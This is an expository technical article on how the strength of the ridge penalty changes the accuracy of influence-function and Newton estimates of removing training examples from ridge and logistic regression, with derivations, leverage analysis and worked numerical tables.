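# How L2 regularisation strength affects influence-function estimates of removing training examples from linear models

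## What influence estimates predict and where the ridge penalty enters

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if it were refitted without some of its training examples. Retraining measures this change directly but requires a new fit for each set of examples, while the influence function needs only the existing fit. Researchers use it to trace predictions back to training data, approximate cross-validation, and erase a person's data from a model without retraining.

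The estimate is an approximation, and for linear models its quality depends a good deal on the strength of the L2 penalty (also called the ridge penalty or weight decay), which discourages large weights. A stronger penalty usually brings the estimate closer to the result of retraining, because each example then supplies a smaller share of the training objective's curvature (its leverage), so removing it has less effect.

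Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how badly a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Louis Jaeckel described the idea in 1972 as the "infinitesimal jackknife", and Frank Hampel developed it in a 1974 paper. In 1977, R. Dennis Cook published a related method for detecting influential observations in linear regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the idea to machine learning.

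### The training objective and the retraining effect

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Linear regression takes the sum as its prediction, and logistic regression converts it into a probability. Training means finding the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, a number that grows as the model fits that example worse, and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Call the minimising weights $\hat\theta$. Now remove a set $W$ of $k$ examples, minimise again with the same $\lambda$, and call the new weights $\hat\theta_{-W}$. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the weights, the retraining effect is $f(\hat\theta_{-W})-f(\hat\theta)$. This is the set-up of Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring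 Group Effects*.

With a convex loss and a positive $\lambda$, the training objective has exactly one minimum, so removing an example and retraining has a single, definite effect. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, where Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the effect of removing an example is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining. They also note that networks usually violate the conditions under which the influence formula is well defined.

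Linear models still matter for neural networks, because people often fit them on a network's frozen features. In *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, Cui (2026) did this for handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Some attribution methods also reduce the whole network to a linear problem. For example, TRAK approximates a network by a related logistic regression, as Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) explain in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used TRAK to choose training data for language models.

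### Slopes, curvature and the influence estimate

The gradient of a loss, written $\nabla\ell_i$, is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. At $\hat\theta$ the slope of the whole objective is zero in every direction, but the slopes of the individual losses are not. They cancel against each other and against the slope of the penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)+\lambda\hat\theta=0 .$$

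Removing an example takes one term out of this balance, so the weights move until the remaining terms balance. How far they move depends on how quickly the slopes change along the way. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, describes how quickly the slopes change.

Suppose a model has two weights and the Hessian of its objective has eigenvalues 100 and 1, which are the curvatures in a steep direction and a flat one. A push of size 1 in each direction moves the weights by 1/100 in the steep direction and by 1 in the flat one. The L2 penalty adds $\lambda$ to both curvatures. With $\lambda=10$ they become 110 and 11, and the same push moves the weights by about 0.009 and 0.09. Movement in the steep direction has barely changed, while movement in the flat direction has shrunk elevenfold. The penalty therefore has the most effect in the directions that the data constrain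 least, which are also the directions in which, as Cui notes, removing an example moves the weights most.

To derive the estimate, let the examples leave gradually. Give every loss in $W$ the weight $1-t$, so that $t=0$ is the original training set and $t=1$ is full removal, and let $\theta_t$ be the minimiser at each stage. The balance of slopes now reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)-t\sum_{i\in W}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)+\lambda\theta_t=0 .$$

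Differentiate this with respect to $t$ and then set $t=0$. The first and last terms give the Hessian times the speed at which the weights move. The middle term gives the summed gradient of the departing examples, plus a piece multiplied by $t$, which vanishes at $t=0$. What remains is

$$H\,\theta'_0=g_W,\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)+\lambda I,\qquad g_W=\sum_{i\in W}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

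The weights therefore set off with velocity $H^{-1}g_W$. The influence estimate extends this initial motion in a straight line all the way to $t=1$ and, by the chain rule, converts it into a change in $f$:

$$\text{influence estimate}=\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}g_W .$$

Koh and Liang describe the role of $H^{-1}$ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal. The description is slightly generous, since $H$ also contains the curvature of the examples on their way out, and the straight-line extrapolation never deducts it. (The Newton estimate does deduct it, at the price of a new matrix inverse for each set removed.)

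Statisticians usually define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, so its sign is the opposite of a removal estimate's. Some authors also use the name for the Newton estimate. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) calls its update an influence function, although the update's Hessian covers only the remaining examples.

### Which quantity, and which kind of accuracy

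The formula works for any smooth $f$. Koh and colleagues study three choices of $f$, one of which is the test prediction $\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}$, the model's raw score for a new input. This score is linear in the weights, so converting a change in weights into a change in score adds no further error.

The test loss is the loss on a new labelled example. It is a curved function of the weights, and the formula replaces the curve with its tangent, so an estimate of the test loss can be poor even where the estimated weights are good. One remedy is to estimate the new weights first and then evaluate the loss at those weights. Koh and colleagues recommend this for curved quantities, though it takes some extra computation, but they found that it did little to improve estimates of the third quantity, the self-loss.

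The self-loss is the model's total loss on the removed examples. Here $\nabla f$ equals $g_W$, so the estimate is $g_W^\top H^{-1}g_W$, which is never negative. The self-loss is useful because its average change over all sets of size $k$ is the amount by which the leave-$k$-out cross-validation loss exceeds the training loss. For test prediction and test loss, the estimated influence of a group is the sum of its members' influences, so one number per example is enough for any group. The self-loss estimate contains cross terms between members, so it needs a separate calculation for each group.

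There are also several ways to score an estimate. Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the retraining effect. Relative error divides that distance by the size of the effect. For many removals, the slope of a plot of effects against estimates gives much the same information. Points on a line of slope 1 are exactly right, and a steeper line means underestimation. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) ignores size and measures only how well the estimates order the removals.

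Absolute and relative error can disagree badly. A useless estimator that returns zero for every removal has an absolute error equal to the size of the retraining effect. Once $\lambda$ is large enough to dominate the Hessian, every effect shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so this estimator's absolute error falls towards zero while its relative error stays at 100%. A falling absolute error is therefore weak evidence that a stronger penalty has improved the estimates.

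Rank correlation can also mislead, because it ignores scale. An estimator that returns one tenth of every effect has a perfect rank correlation and a relative error of 90%. Koh and colleagues found a milder version of this on real data. When they removed groups of up to a quarter of the training set from logistic regression models, rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, even though the absolute and relative errors could be large. Rubinstein and Hopkins likewise describe influence functions as good at predicting the qualitative pattern of a change but often wrong about its scale. Rank correlation can also be low when errors are small, because errors of a few percent are enough to change the order of effects that are nearly equal.

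How to score influence estimates depends on their use. To find suspicious training examples to inspect, the estimates need to rank the examples correctly. Cross-validation needs accurate magnitudes because it estimates the expected loss. For data deletion, the absolute distance between the updated parameters and those from retraining matters, because any remaining difference can reveal something about the deleted person.

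### What happens to the penalty when examples leave

So far the loss has been a sum, and $\lambda$ has stayed fixed when examples left. Many authors instead minimise the average loss plus a penalty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda/n}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

On the full training set, the averaged objective with penalty $\lambda/n$ is equivalent to the summed objective with penalty $\lambda$, since multiplying the first by $n$ gives the second. They stop being equivalent when $k$ examples are removed and the model is retrained with $\lambda/n$ held fixed. Multiplying the new average by $n-k$ gives a summed loss with total penalty $\lambda(1-k/n)$, so removing a tenth of the data also removes a tenth of the penalty.

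The influence estimate has to follow suit. Let the penalty strength in the derivation fall gradually too, as $\lambda(1-tk/n)$. Differentiating at $t=0$ then produces one more term:

$$\theta'_0=H^{-1}\Big(g_W+k\,\frac{\lambda}{n}\,\hat\theta\Big).$$

This correction is written in different ways across papers. Guo and colleagues, whose $\lambda$ is the penalty per example, write it explicitly as $\lambda$ times the weights for one deletion and $m\lambda$ times the weights for a batch of $m$. Koh and Liang fold the penalty into each example's loss in a footnote, so their gradient already contains it. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, do the same by placing the penalty inside the average. Öllerer, Croux and Alfons (2015), in *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators*, derive the older statistical version for ridge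 regression, in which an observation's influence includes a term for the bias that the penalty causes. At the ridge solution, that term equals minus the per-example penalty times the weights, which is the same correction with the sign for adding an observation.

The term is easy to forget, and a model with a single weight shows the effect of omitting it. The model fits one number $\theta$ to 100 observations with squared loss $\tfrac12(y_i-\theta)^2$. The observations average 2, and the one removed has the value 5. The retraining effects below use the averaged convention.

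| Penalty per example ($\lambda/n$) | Retraining effect | Estimate with the extra term | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.03000 | −0.02970 | −0.02990 |
| 1 | −0.01515 | −0.01500 | −0.02000 |
| 100 | −0.000300 | −0.000297 | −0.000493 |

Omitting the term makes little difference when the penalty is weak, but the estimate without it is 32% too large at $\lambda/n=1$ and 64% too large at $\lambda/n=100$. The absolute error in the last row is tiny because all the values there are tiny, but the relative error grows with the penalty and levels off at 65%. Removing an observation of exactly 2 leaves the average of the data unchanged, so under the averaged convention retraining without it gives the same model, yet the uncorrected estimate is still nonzero at every penalty strength.

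At $\hat\theta$, the gradients of all $n$ examples add up to $-\lambda\hat\theta$, so a typical group of $k$ examples has a total gradient of about $-k(\lambda/n)\hat\theta$. The extra term cancels exactly this typical part, leaving only the difference between the removed examples and the rest. Under the summed convention, the typical part belongs in the estimate because removing data while keeping the penalty unchanged does shrink the weights.

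Cui shows that, in models with roughly as many features as examples and a fixed penalty per example, rescaling the penalty after one deletion shifts the weights by an amount of order $1/n$. The deletion itself typically shifts them by the much larger order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the correction for rescaling is negligible for single examples in that setting. The correction is most likely to matter when there are few features, the penalty is strong or a large group of examples is removed.

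The table also shows a second, smaller error. Even with the extra term, the estimate is 1% too small in every row, because removing one example in a hundred removes 1% of the penalty's curvature, which the full Hessian $H$ still includes. At large penalties, removing $k$ of $n$ examples makes the estimate too small by the fraction $k/n$, which is trivial for one example but reaches 25% for a quarter of the data. The summed convention has no such minimum error, because removing examples leaves the penalty's contribution to the Hessian unchanged and takes away only the curvature of those examples. In the one-weight model, the estimate without the extra term is correct for that convention, and its relative error falls from about 1% at $\lambda=1$ to about 0.01% at $\lambda=10{,}000$.

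## Ridge regression: the exact error for one removed example

Ridge regression is linear regression with the L2 penalty. Its training objective is quadratic, so both the result of retraining without one example and the error of the influence estimate have exact formulas. In the one-weight model above, the error arose because the Hessian still included the removed example's curvature. With many weights the cause is the same, but the size of the error also depends on the direction of the example's feature vector.

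Give each example the loss $\tfrac12(y_i-x_i^\top\theta)^2$, stack the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and collect the targets in a vector $Y$. The Hessian is then $A=X^\top X+\lambda I$, and the fitted weights satisfy $A\hat\theta=X^\top Y$. The example to remove has features $x$, target $y$ and residual $r=y-x^\top\hat\theta$. Removing it, with $\lambda$ unchanged, takes $xx^\top$ away from $A$ and $xy$ away from the right-hand side:

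$$(A-xx^\top)\,\hat\theta_{-i}=X^\top Y-xy .$$

Substituting $A\hat\theta$ for $X^\top Y$ and collecting terms gives

$$(A-xx^\top)(\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta)=-x\,r .$$

What remains is to invert $A-xx^\top$. The Sherman–Morrison identity does this for any matrix that loses a single product of this kind:

$$(A-xx^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}+\frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1-x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

Write $h=x^\top A^{-1}x$ for the leverage. Multiplying the identity by $x$ turns the right-hand side into $A^{-1}x\,\big(1+\tfrac{h}{1-h}\big)$, which is $A^{-1}x/(1-h)$. The exact change in the weights and the influence estimate of it are therefore

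$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=-\frac{A^{-1}x\,r}{1-h},\qquad \text{influence estimate}=-A^{-1}x\,r .$$

The estimate points in exactly the same direction as the true change but is only $1-h$ times as long, so its relative error is $h$.

Both expressions contain the term $xr$. The exact formula multiplies it by the inverse Hessian of the remaining examples, while the influence estimate uses the inverse Hessian of all the examples. This is the only difference, so for squared loss the whole error in the weights comes from not updating the Hessian. The Newton estimate updates it and gives the retrained weights in one step, because a quadratic objective has the same Hessian at all weights. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) use the same omission to explain why Newton steps outperform influence functions more generally.

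In practice, the influence estimate is unnecessary for this problem, since dividing by $1-h$ takes almost no computation once $A^{-1}$ is available. Ridge regression is still useful because it isolates one source of error. *TICDA* (2026), a method for tracing the predictions of in-context tabular models back to the examples in their input, uses the exact ridge formula as a benchmark for its first-order scores.

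### What leverage measures

Removing the example moves the weights along the direction $v=A^{-1}x$. The curvature of the objective along $v$ is $v^\top Av=h$, and the example contributes $(x^\top v)^2=h^2$ of it, which is a fraction $h$. Removing the example leaves a fraction $1-h$ of the curvature, so the same gradient moves the weights $1/(1-h)$ times as far as it would under the full curvature.

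Hoaglin and Welsch, in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, approached leverage by asking how strongly each target value affects each fitted value. In ridge regression, raising an example's target by one unit raises the model's prediction for that example by its leverage, $h$. When $h$ is near 1, the prediction changes by almost as much as the target. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes leverage more loosely, as a measure of whether an example's features are an outlier among those of the other examples.

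The gradual removal from the previous section shows where the missing distance goes. If the example's weight in the objective is $1-t$, the fitted weights are

$$\theta_t=\hat\theta-\frac{t}{1-th}\,A^{-1}x\,r ,$$

and their speed is $1/(1-th)^2$ times the speed at the start. With $h=0.8$ they finish 25 times faster than they began, and halfway through the removal they have covered only 17% of the distance. An extrapolation from the initial speed misses all of this acceleration. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, worked out the slopes at both ends of this path for regression without a penalty. They chose to emphasise full deletion partly because its value lies between the two.

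The factor $1-h$ does not depend on the target or the residual, so the relative error depends only on the features and the penalty. It is also the same for every test prediction. If the removed example has leverage 0.3, its estimated effect on each test prediction is 30% too small, but the estimates still rank the test inputs correctly by effect.

Comparing removed examples is riskier, because each has its own leverage. Suppose one example has leverage 0.8 and an estimated effect of 0.4, while another has leverage 0.05 and an estimated effect of 0.95. The actual effects are 2 and 1, so the estimates rank the examples in the wrong order. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) warn in *Newfluence* that this can make a highly influential example look unimportant in models with many features.

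### How the penalty lowers leverage

Since $A$ contains $\lambda I$, the derivative of $A^{-1}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-A^{-2}$, and so

$$\frac{dh}{d\lambda}=-x^\top A^{-2}x=-\|A^{-1}x\|^2 .$$

This is negative for every example with nonzero features, so a stronger penalty always lowers the relative error of the estimated weight change when one example is removed from ridge regression. Leverage can fall faster for an example whose leverage is already lower. Suppose the data consist of two examples with perpendicular features, and $\lambda=1$. If their squared feature lengths are 99 and 0.25, their leverages are 0.99 and 0.2, and a small increase in $\lambda$ lowers the second leverage about 16 times as fast as the first.

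The absolute error can increase when a penalty is added. If a model without a penalty fits an example perfectly, the residual is zero, removing the example changes nothing, and the influence estimate is correctly zero. Adding a penalty shrinks the weights and creates a residual, so removing the example now changes the model, and the influence estimate has an error.

A simple bound holds without any knowledge of the other examples. Together with the penalty, they contribute curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so

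$$h\le\frac{\|x\|^2}{\|x\|^2+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of nine times the squared feature length is therefore enough to keep the relative error at or below 10%. The actual error is often far below the bound, because in a large dataset the other examples usually add far more curvature than the penalty does.

How much the penalty matters depends on the direction, and the singular value decomposition of the features makes this explicit. It writes $X=UDV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in feature space and the squared singular value $d_j^2$ is the total curvature that the data supply in direction $j$. For example $i$,

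$$h_i=\sum_j u_{ij}^2\,\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}.$$

Here $u_{ij}^2$ is the share of the data's curvature in direction $j$ that comes from example $i$. The penalty multiplies each share by a factor between 0 and 1, which equals one half when $\lambda=d_j^2$. The factor is close to 1 in directions where the data's curvature is much larger than $\lambda$, so the penalty has little effect there. It is close to 0 where the curvature is much smaller than $\lambda$, so those directions contribute almost nothing to the leverage.

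### A weakly constrained direction and a well constrained one

Suppose the removed example has a feature vector of length 2, so it contributes curvature 4 in its own direction, and the other examples contribute curvature 1 there. Its leverage is then $h=4/(5+\lambda)$. To compare actual weights, let the other examples be a single example with feature 1 and target 1, and let the removed example have target 7.

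| Penalty strength ($\lambda$) | Leverage | Retraining effect on the weight | Influence estimate | Fraction captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −2.000 | −0.400 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.40 | −1.333 | −0.800 | 60% |
| 45 | 0.08 | −0.278 | −0.256 | 92% |

Between the first row and the second, the retraining effect shrinks by a third while the influence estimate doubles. The estimate grows because the removed example's residual is larger. Without a penalty, the model fits that example so closely that the residual is only 1, and a small residual gives a small gradient. At $\lambda=5$ the residual is 4. High leverage therefore makes the influence estimate understate an example's importance, and the penalty partly corrects this.

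At $\lambda=45$ the influence estimate accurately describes how the model would change, but the model hardly fits the data. The weight is only 0.3, and the model predicts 0.6 for an example whose target is 7.

If the other examples contribute curvature 396 instead of 1, the leverage is $4/(400+\lambda)$, which is 1% without a penalty and 0.9% at $\lambda=45$. The estimate captures about 99% of the change in both cases, so the penalty can barely improve it.

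Most datasets have directions of both kinds, and a few observations can have very high leverage even when the average is low. In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) looked at designs with 100 observations and ten features, fitted without a penalty. The average leverage was 0.11, but with skewed features the largest was 0.68. The influence estimate for that observation would capture only 32% of the weight change from removing it.

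### The self-loss is harder to estimate

The error is larger for the self-loss, because the loss is a curved function of the weights. Measure the self-loss as the squared error $(y-x^\top\theta)^2$, without the factor of one half. Its gradient at $\hat\theta$ is $-2xr$, so the influence estimate of its change is

$$(-2xr)^\top(-A^{-1}x\,r)=2r^2h .$$

For the exact change, put the retrained weights into the residual. The prediction for the removed example falls by $hr/(1-h)$, which takes the residual from $r$ to $r/(1-h)$. The squared error therefore rises by

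$$\frac{r^2}{(1-h)^2}-r^2=\frac{r^2(2h-h^2)}{(1-h)^2}.$$

The estimate captures a fraction $2(1-h)^2/(2-h)$ of the exact change. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derive both the estimate and the exact change for regression without a penalty, and the same algebra holds for ridge once $A$ includes $\lambda I$. They also give the Newton estimate, $2r^2h/(1-h)$, which uses the exact weights after removal but approximates the change in loss linearly.

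The opposite combination, which is the remedy from the previous section, evaluates the true loss at the influence-estimated weights. In ridge regression this gives a residual of $r(1+h)$, while exact removal gives $r/(1-h)$. The next table continues the example in which the other training examples contribute curvature 1. Its last three columns give the fraction of the actual increase in loss that each method captures.

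| $\lambda$ | Actual increase in squared error | Influence estimate | True loss at the influence-estimated weights | Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 7% | 9% | 33% |
| 5 | 28.4 | 45% | 54% | 75% |
| 45 | 7.4 | 88% | 92% | 96% |

Evaluating the true loss helps only a little when leverage is high, because the estimated weights are far from the retrained ones. This fits what Koh and colleagues found with logistic models. Correcting the weights helps more, but the tangent approximation to the loss still misses two thirds of the effect at $\lambda=0$. Dorseuil and colleagues show that, as $h$ approaches 1, the fraction of the effect captured falls towards zero like $2(1-h)^2$ for the influence estimate and like $2(1-h)$ for the Newton estimate.

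In the well constrained direction, where the other examples contribute a curvature of 396, the influence estimate captures 98.5% of the increase in self-loss even without a penalty. The choice of method hardly matters at such low leverage, and a test by Dorseuil and colleagues is consistent with this. They used estimated self-loss changes to find the training examples most exposed to membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether an example was in the training set. One of their models was a ridge regression on California house prices, with about 8,000 training examples and few features. Of the most exposed 1% of examples, 13.2% were in the top 5% by the influence estimate and 13.3% were in the top 5% by the Newton estimate, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs.

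### The same identity in regression diagnostics

Regression analysts used the exact deletion formula for decades before influence functions reached machine learning. Tipton credits David Allen (1974) with the result that the prediction error for a held-out observation is $r/(1-h)$. A single fit yields all of these errors, and the sum of their squares is the PRESS (prediction sum of squares) statistic.

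Welsch and Kuh built several diagnostics on the formula. DFBETAS divides the change in each coefficient by an estimate of that coefficient's standard error. DFFIT is the change in an observation's own fitted value, $hr/(1-h)$. They suggested paying attention to any observation whose leverage exceeds twice the average, a threshold of $2p/n$ for $p$ coefficients and $n$ observations. With ten observations per coefficient the threshold is 0.2, and the influence estimate for an observation just above it is 20% too small.

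The best known of these measures comes from Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*. Cook's distance combines the size of the residual with the leverage:

$$D=\frac{r^2}{p\,s^2}\,\frac{h}{(1-h)^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the noise. The squared $1-h$ in the denominator is there because the distance is quadratic in the exact change in the coefficients. An influence estimate in its place would give $r^2h/(ps^2)$, which at a leverage of 0.8 is 25 times too small. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, later treated these methods at book length.

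These diagnostics were designed for ordinary least squares, but Welsch and Kuh describe a way to extend them to ridge regression. They add one artificial observation per weight, with target 0, a feature value of $\sqrt\lambda$ for that weight and zeros for the others. Ordinary least squares on the enlarged dataset gives exactly the ridge solution, and each real observation's leverage becomes $x^\top A^{-1}x$. The leverage that the real observations lose goes to the artificial ones. In the worked example at $\lambda=45$, the artificial observation has 90% of the leverage, the removed example 8% and the other example 2%.

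Most ridge software leaves the intercept out of the penalty, which adds a term of $1/n$ to the leverage, as *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) notes for held-out errors. This term does not shrink as $\lambda$ grows, so even with a very large penalty on the other weights, the influence estimate remains too small by a fraction $1/n$. This error matters only in very small datasets.

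These formulas also assume that $\lambda$ stays the same after the removal. Analysts often choose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which in ridge regression minimises the sum of the squares of $r/(1-h)$. High-leverage observations get extra weight in that sum, so removing one can change the chosen $\lambda$ as well as the fit. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) studies this effect. If retraining includes choosing $\lambda$ again, dividing by $1-h$ no longer gives the exact answer.

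## Logistic regression: two sources of error and how the penalty affects each

In ridge regression the Hessian is the same at all weights, so the only error in the influence estimate of the new weights comes from using a Hessian that still includes the removed example. Logistic regression has a second source of error. Its Hessian depends on the weights, so it changes between the old fit and the new one, and the influence estimate doesn't account for that change.

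### Curvature depends on the fitted probability

Logistic regression turns the score $x^\top\theta$ into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-x^\top\theta})$ that the label is positive. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual label. With $y=1$ for a positive label and $y=0$ for a negative one, its first two derivatives are

$$\nabla\ell=(p-y)\,x,\qquad \nabla^2\ell=p(1-p)\,xx^\top .$$

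The Hessian and the leverage are therefore

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i .$$

The only difference from ridge regression is the factor $p(1-p)$, the example's curvature weight. It is 0.25 at a fitted probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.99, so an example with a fitted probability very close to 0 or 1 contributes almost no curvature.

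Because the curvature weight never exceeds one quarter, the simple leverage bound from ridge regression becomes tighter here:

$$h\le\frac{\|x\|^2}{\|x\|^2+4\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 2.25 times the squared feature length keeps the leverage at or below 10%, compared with nine times for squared loss.

### The Newton estimate

Newton's method minimises a function by replacing it with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current point, then jumping to the minimum of the quadratic. The Newton estimate makes one such jump on the objective without the removed examples, starting from the weights fitted to all the data. At those weights the slope of the reduced objective is $-g_W$, since the full objective has slope zero there. The estimated change in the weights is

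$$(H-H_W)^{-1}g_W,\qquad H_W=\sum_{i\in W}\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

For one example, this is again the influence estimate divided by $1-h$, but here the result is only approximate because the quadratic matches the logistic objective only near the starting point.

The one-step approximation goes back to Pregibon (1981), who wanted to find the observations that distort a logistic fit without refitting the model for each one. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon said the diagnostics would take almost no extra work, given suitable software. Rodríguez's lecture notes explain that iterating every refit to convergence would take a lot of computation, and that the one-step version lets analysts reuse the standard formula for Cook's distance. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, Pregibon found the single step remarkably accurate.

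Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, applied the same step to a wide class of penalised models, to approximate cross-validation from a single fit. Their formula for the score of a held-out example, written for logistic regression, is

$$x^\top\hat\theta+\frac{p-y}{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

They also mention earlier versions for particular models, including one by le Cessie and van Houwelingen in 1992 for logistic regression with a ridge penalty.

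### Three Hessians for one gradient

Retraining can be written in the same form as the two estimates. On the straight line from the old weights to the retrained ones, the slope of the reduced objective goes from $-g_W$ to zero. If $\bar H$ is the average Hessian of the reduced objective along that line, then

$$\hat\theta_{-W}-\hat\theta=\bar H^{-1}g_W .$$

The weight change from retraining and both estimates of it multiply the same gradient by an inverse Hessian, but the Hessians differ. The influence estimate uses the Hessian of all the examples at the old weights. The Newton estimate excludes the removed examples but still evaluates the Hessian at the old weights. The exact change uses $\bar H$, the average of this reduced Hessian along the path from the old weights to the retrained weights. Computing $\bar H$ requires the retrained weights, but the formula shows that both estimates leave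 out how the Hessian changes along that path, and that the influence estimate also leaves out the effect of removing examples on the Hessian.

Koh and colleagues split the error of the influence estimate accordingly:

$$\text{retraining}-\text{influence}=(\text{retraining}-\text{Newton})+(\text{Newton}-\text{influence}).$$

The first bracket is the error from changes in the loss's curvature between the original and retrained parameters. It is zero for squared loss, and for other losses it has an upper bound that falls as the inverse cube of the sum of $\lambda$ and the smallest eigenvalue of the data's curvature. The second bracket is the error from not updating the Hessian after removing the examples, plus another term when the predicted quantity is nonlinear in the parameters.

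### Ten examples with one feature

Suppose a dataset has ten examples that all have the single feature 1, eight of them positive and two negative. Without a penalty, the model fits a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a weight of $\ln 4\approx1.386$. Each example has curvature weight 0.16, so the Hessian is 1.6 and every leverage is 0.1.

Removing one negative example leaves nine, of which eight are positive, so the weight rises to $\ln 8\approx2.079$, a change of 0.693. The removed example has gradient 0.8. The influence estimate is $0.8/1.6=0.500$, and the Newton estimate is $0.8/1.44=0.556$. The next table adds the removal of a positive example and repeats both removals with a penalty of $\lambda=1.924$, which lowers the fitted probability to two thirds.

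| $\lambda$ | Label removed | Retraining effect on the weight | Influence estimate | Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negative | 0.693 | 0.500 (72%) | 0.556 (80%) |
| 0 | Positive | −0.134 | −0.125 (94%) | −0.139 (104%) |
| 1.924 | Negative | 0.173 | 0.161 (93%) | 0.170 (98%) |
| 1.924 | Positive | −0.084 | −0.080 (95%) | −0.085 (101%) |

In ridge regression, a leverage of 0.1 would mean an error of exactly 10%. In this logistic regression without a penalty, the influence estimate underestimates the change by 28% for a negative example and 6% for a positive one, although both have the same leverage. Leverage still determines the ratio between the influence and Newton estimates of the weight change, but the rest of the error depends on the value the weight moves to when the example is removed.

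Removing a negative example increases the weight and makes predictions more confident. As the weight increases, the curvature of the nine remaining examples falls from 1.44 to 0.89, so the weight moves further than the Newton estimate. Removing a positive example moves the weight back towards zero, where the curvature is larger, so the Newton estimate overshoots slightly. This overshoot partly cancels the error from the outdated Hessian.

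The penalty reduces both errors, but it reduces the error from changing curvature much more. For the removed negative example, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.924 reduces that error from 0.138 to 0.0027, a factor of about 50. The error from the outdated Hessian drops from 0.056 to 0.0091, a factor of about six. As a result, the changing curvature accounts for most of the total error at $\lambda=0$, while the outdated Hessian accounts for more than three quarters of it at $\lambda=1.924$.

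The first error falls so fast partly because the weight moves only a quarter as far with the penalty. The penalty also adds curvature that stays constant as the weight moves, so the total curvature changes by a smaller proportion. Between the old fit and the new one, the curvature of the reduced objective falls by only 3% with the penalty, compared with 38% without it.

A one-weight model probably exaggerates the error from changing curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed logistic regression on random Gaussian features, with far fewer than $\sqrt n$ features for $n$ training examples. They found that when one typical example is removed, the Newton error is of order $d/n^2$ for $d$ features, while the gap between the Newton and influence estimates is of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the Newton error. With 100 features, that suggests a gap roughly ten times as large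 as the Newton error, though the unknown constants could change the figure a good deal. In models with many features, the outdated Hessian, which causes this gap, is usually the larger source of error even before the penalty has any effect.

### The difference between Newton and influence, term by term

Koh and colleagues give an exact expression for the second bracket, their Proposition 2. For a quantity $f$, with $\Delta$ standing for the Newton estimate of the weight change, it reads

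$$\nabla f^\top H^{-1/2}\,D\,H^{-1/2}g_W+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\nabla^2 f\,\Delta+R .$$

All derivatives of $f$ in the first two terms are taken at $\hat\theta$. The matrix $D$ in the first term carries the effect of updating the Hessian:

$$D=\big(I-H^{-1/2}H_WH^{-1/2}\big)^{-1}-I .$$

The matrix $H^{-1/2}H_WH^{-1/2}$ is the curvature of the removed examples as a fraction of the total curvature. When one example is removed, this matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the leverage $h$. The corresponding eigenvalue of $D$ is $h/(1-h)$, and adding 1 to it gives the familiar factor $1/(1-h)$.

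For larger sets, Koh and colleagues show that the eigenvalues of $D$ lie between 0 and $\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's curvature. The removed examples cannot have more curvature than all the data, so their share is at most $\sigma_{\max}/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$. Subtracting this share from 1, inverting the result, and then subtracting 1 gives the upper limit $\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$.

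The upper limit on the eigenvalue falls as $\lambda$ rises, although $\sigma_{\max}$ may also change slightly in logistic regression. The limit is far above the actual eigenvalue. In the ten-example model at $\lambda=1.924$, the limit is 1.16, while the actual eigenvalue for removing one example is 0.057. Reaching 1.16 would require removing all ten examples. Without a penalty, the limit is infinite and the actual eigenvalue is 0.11.

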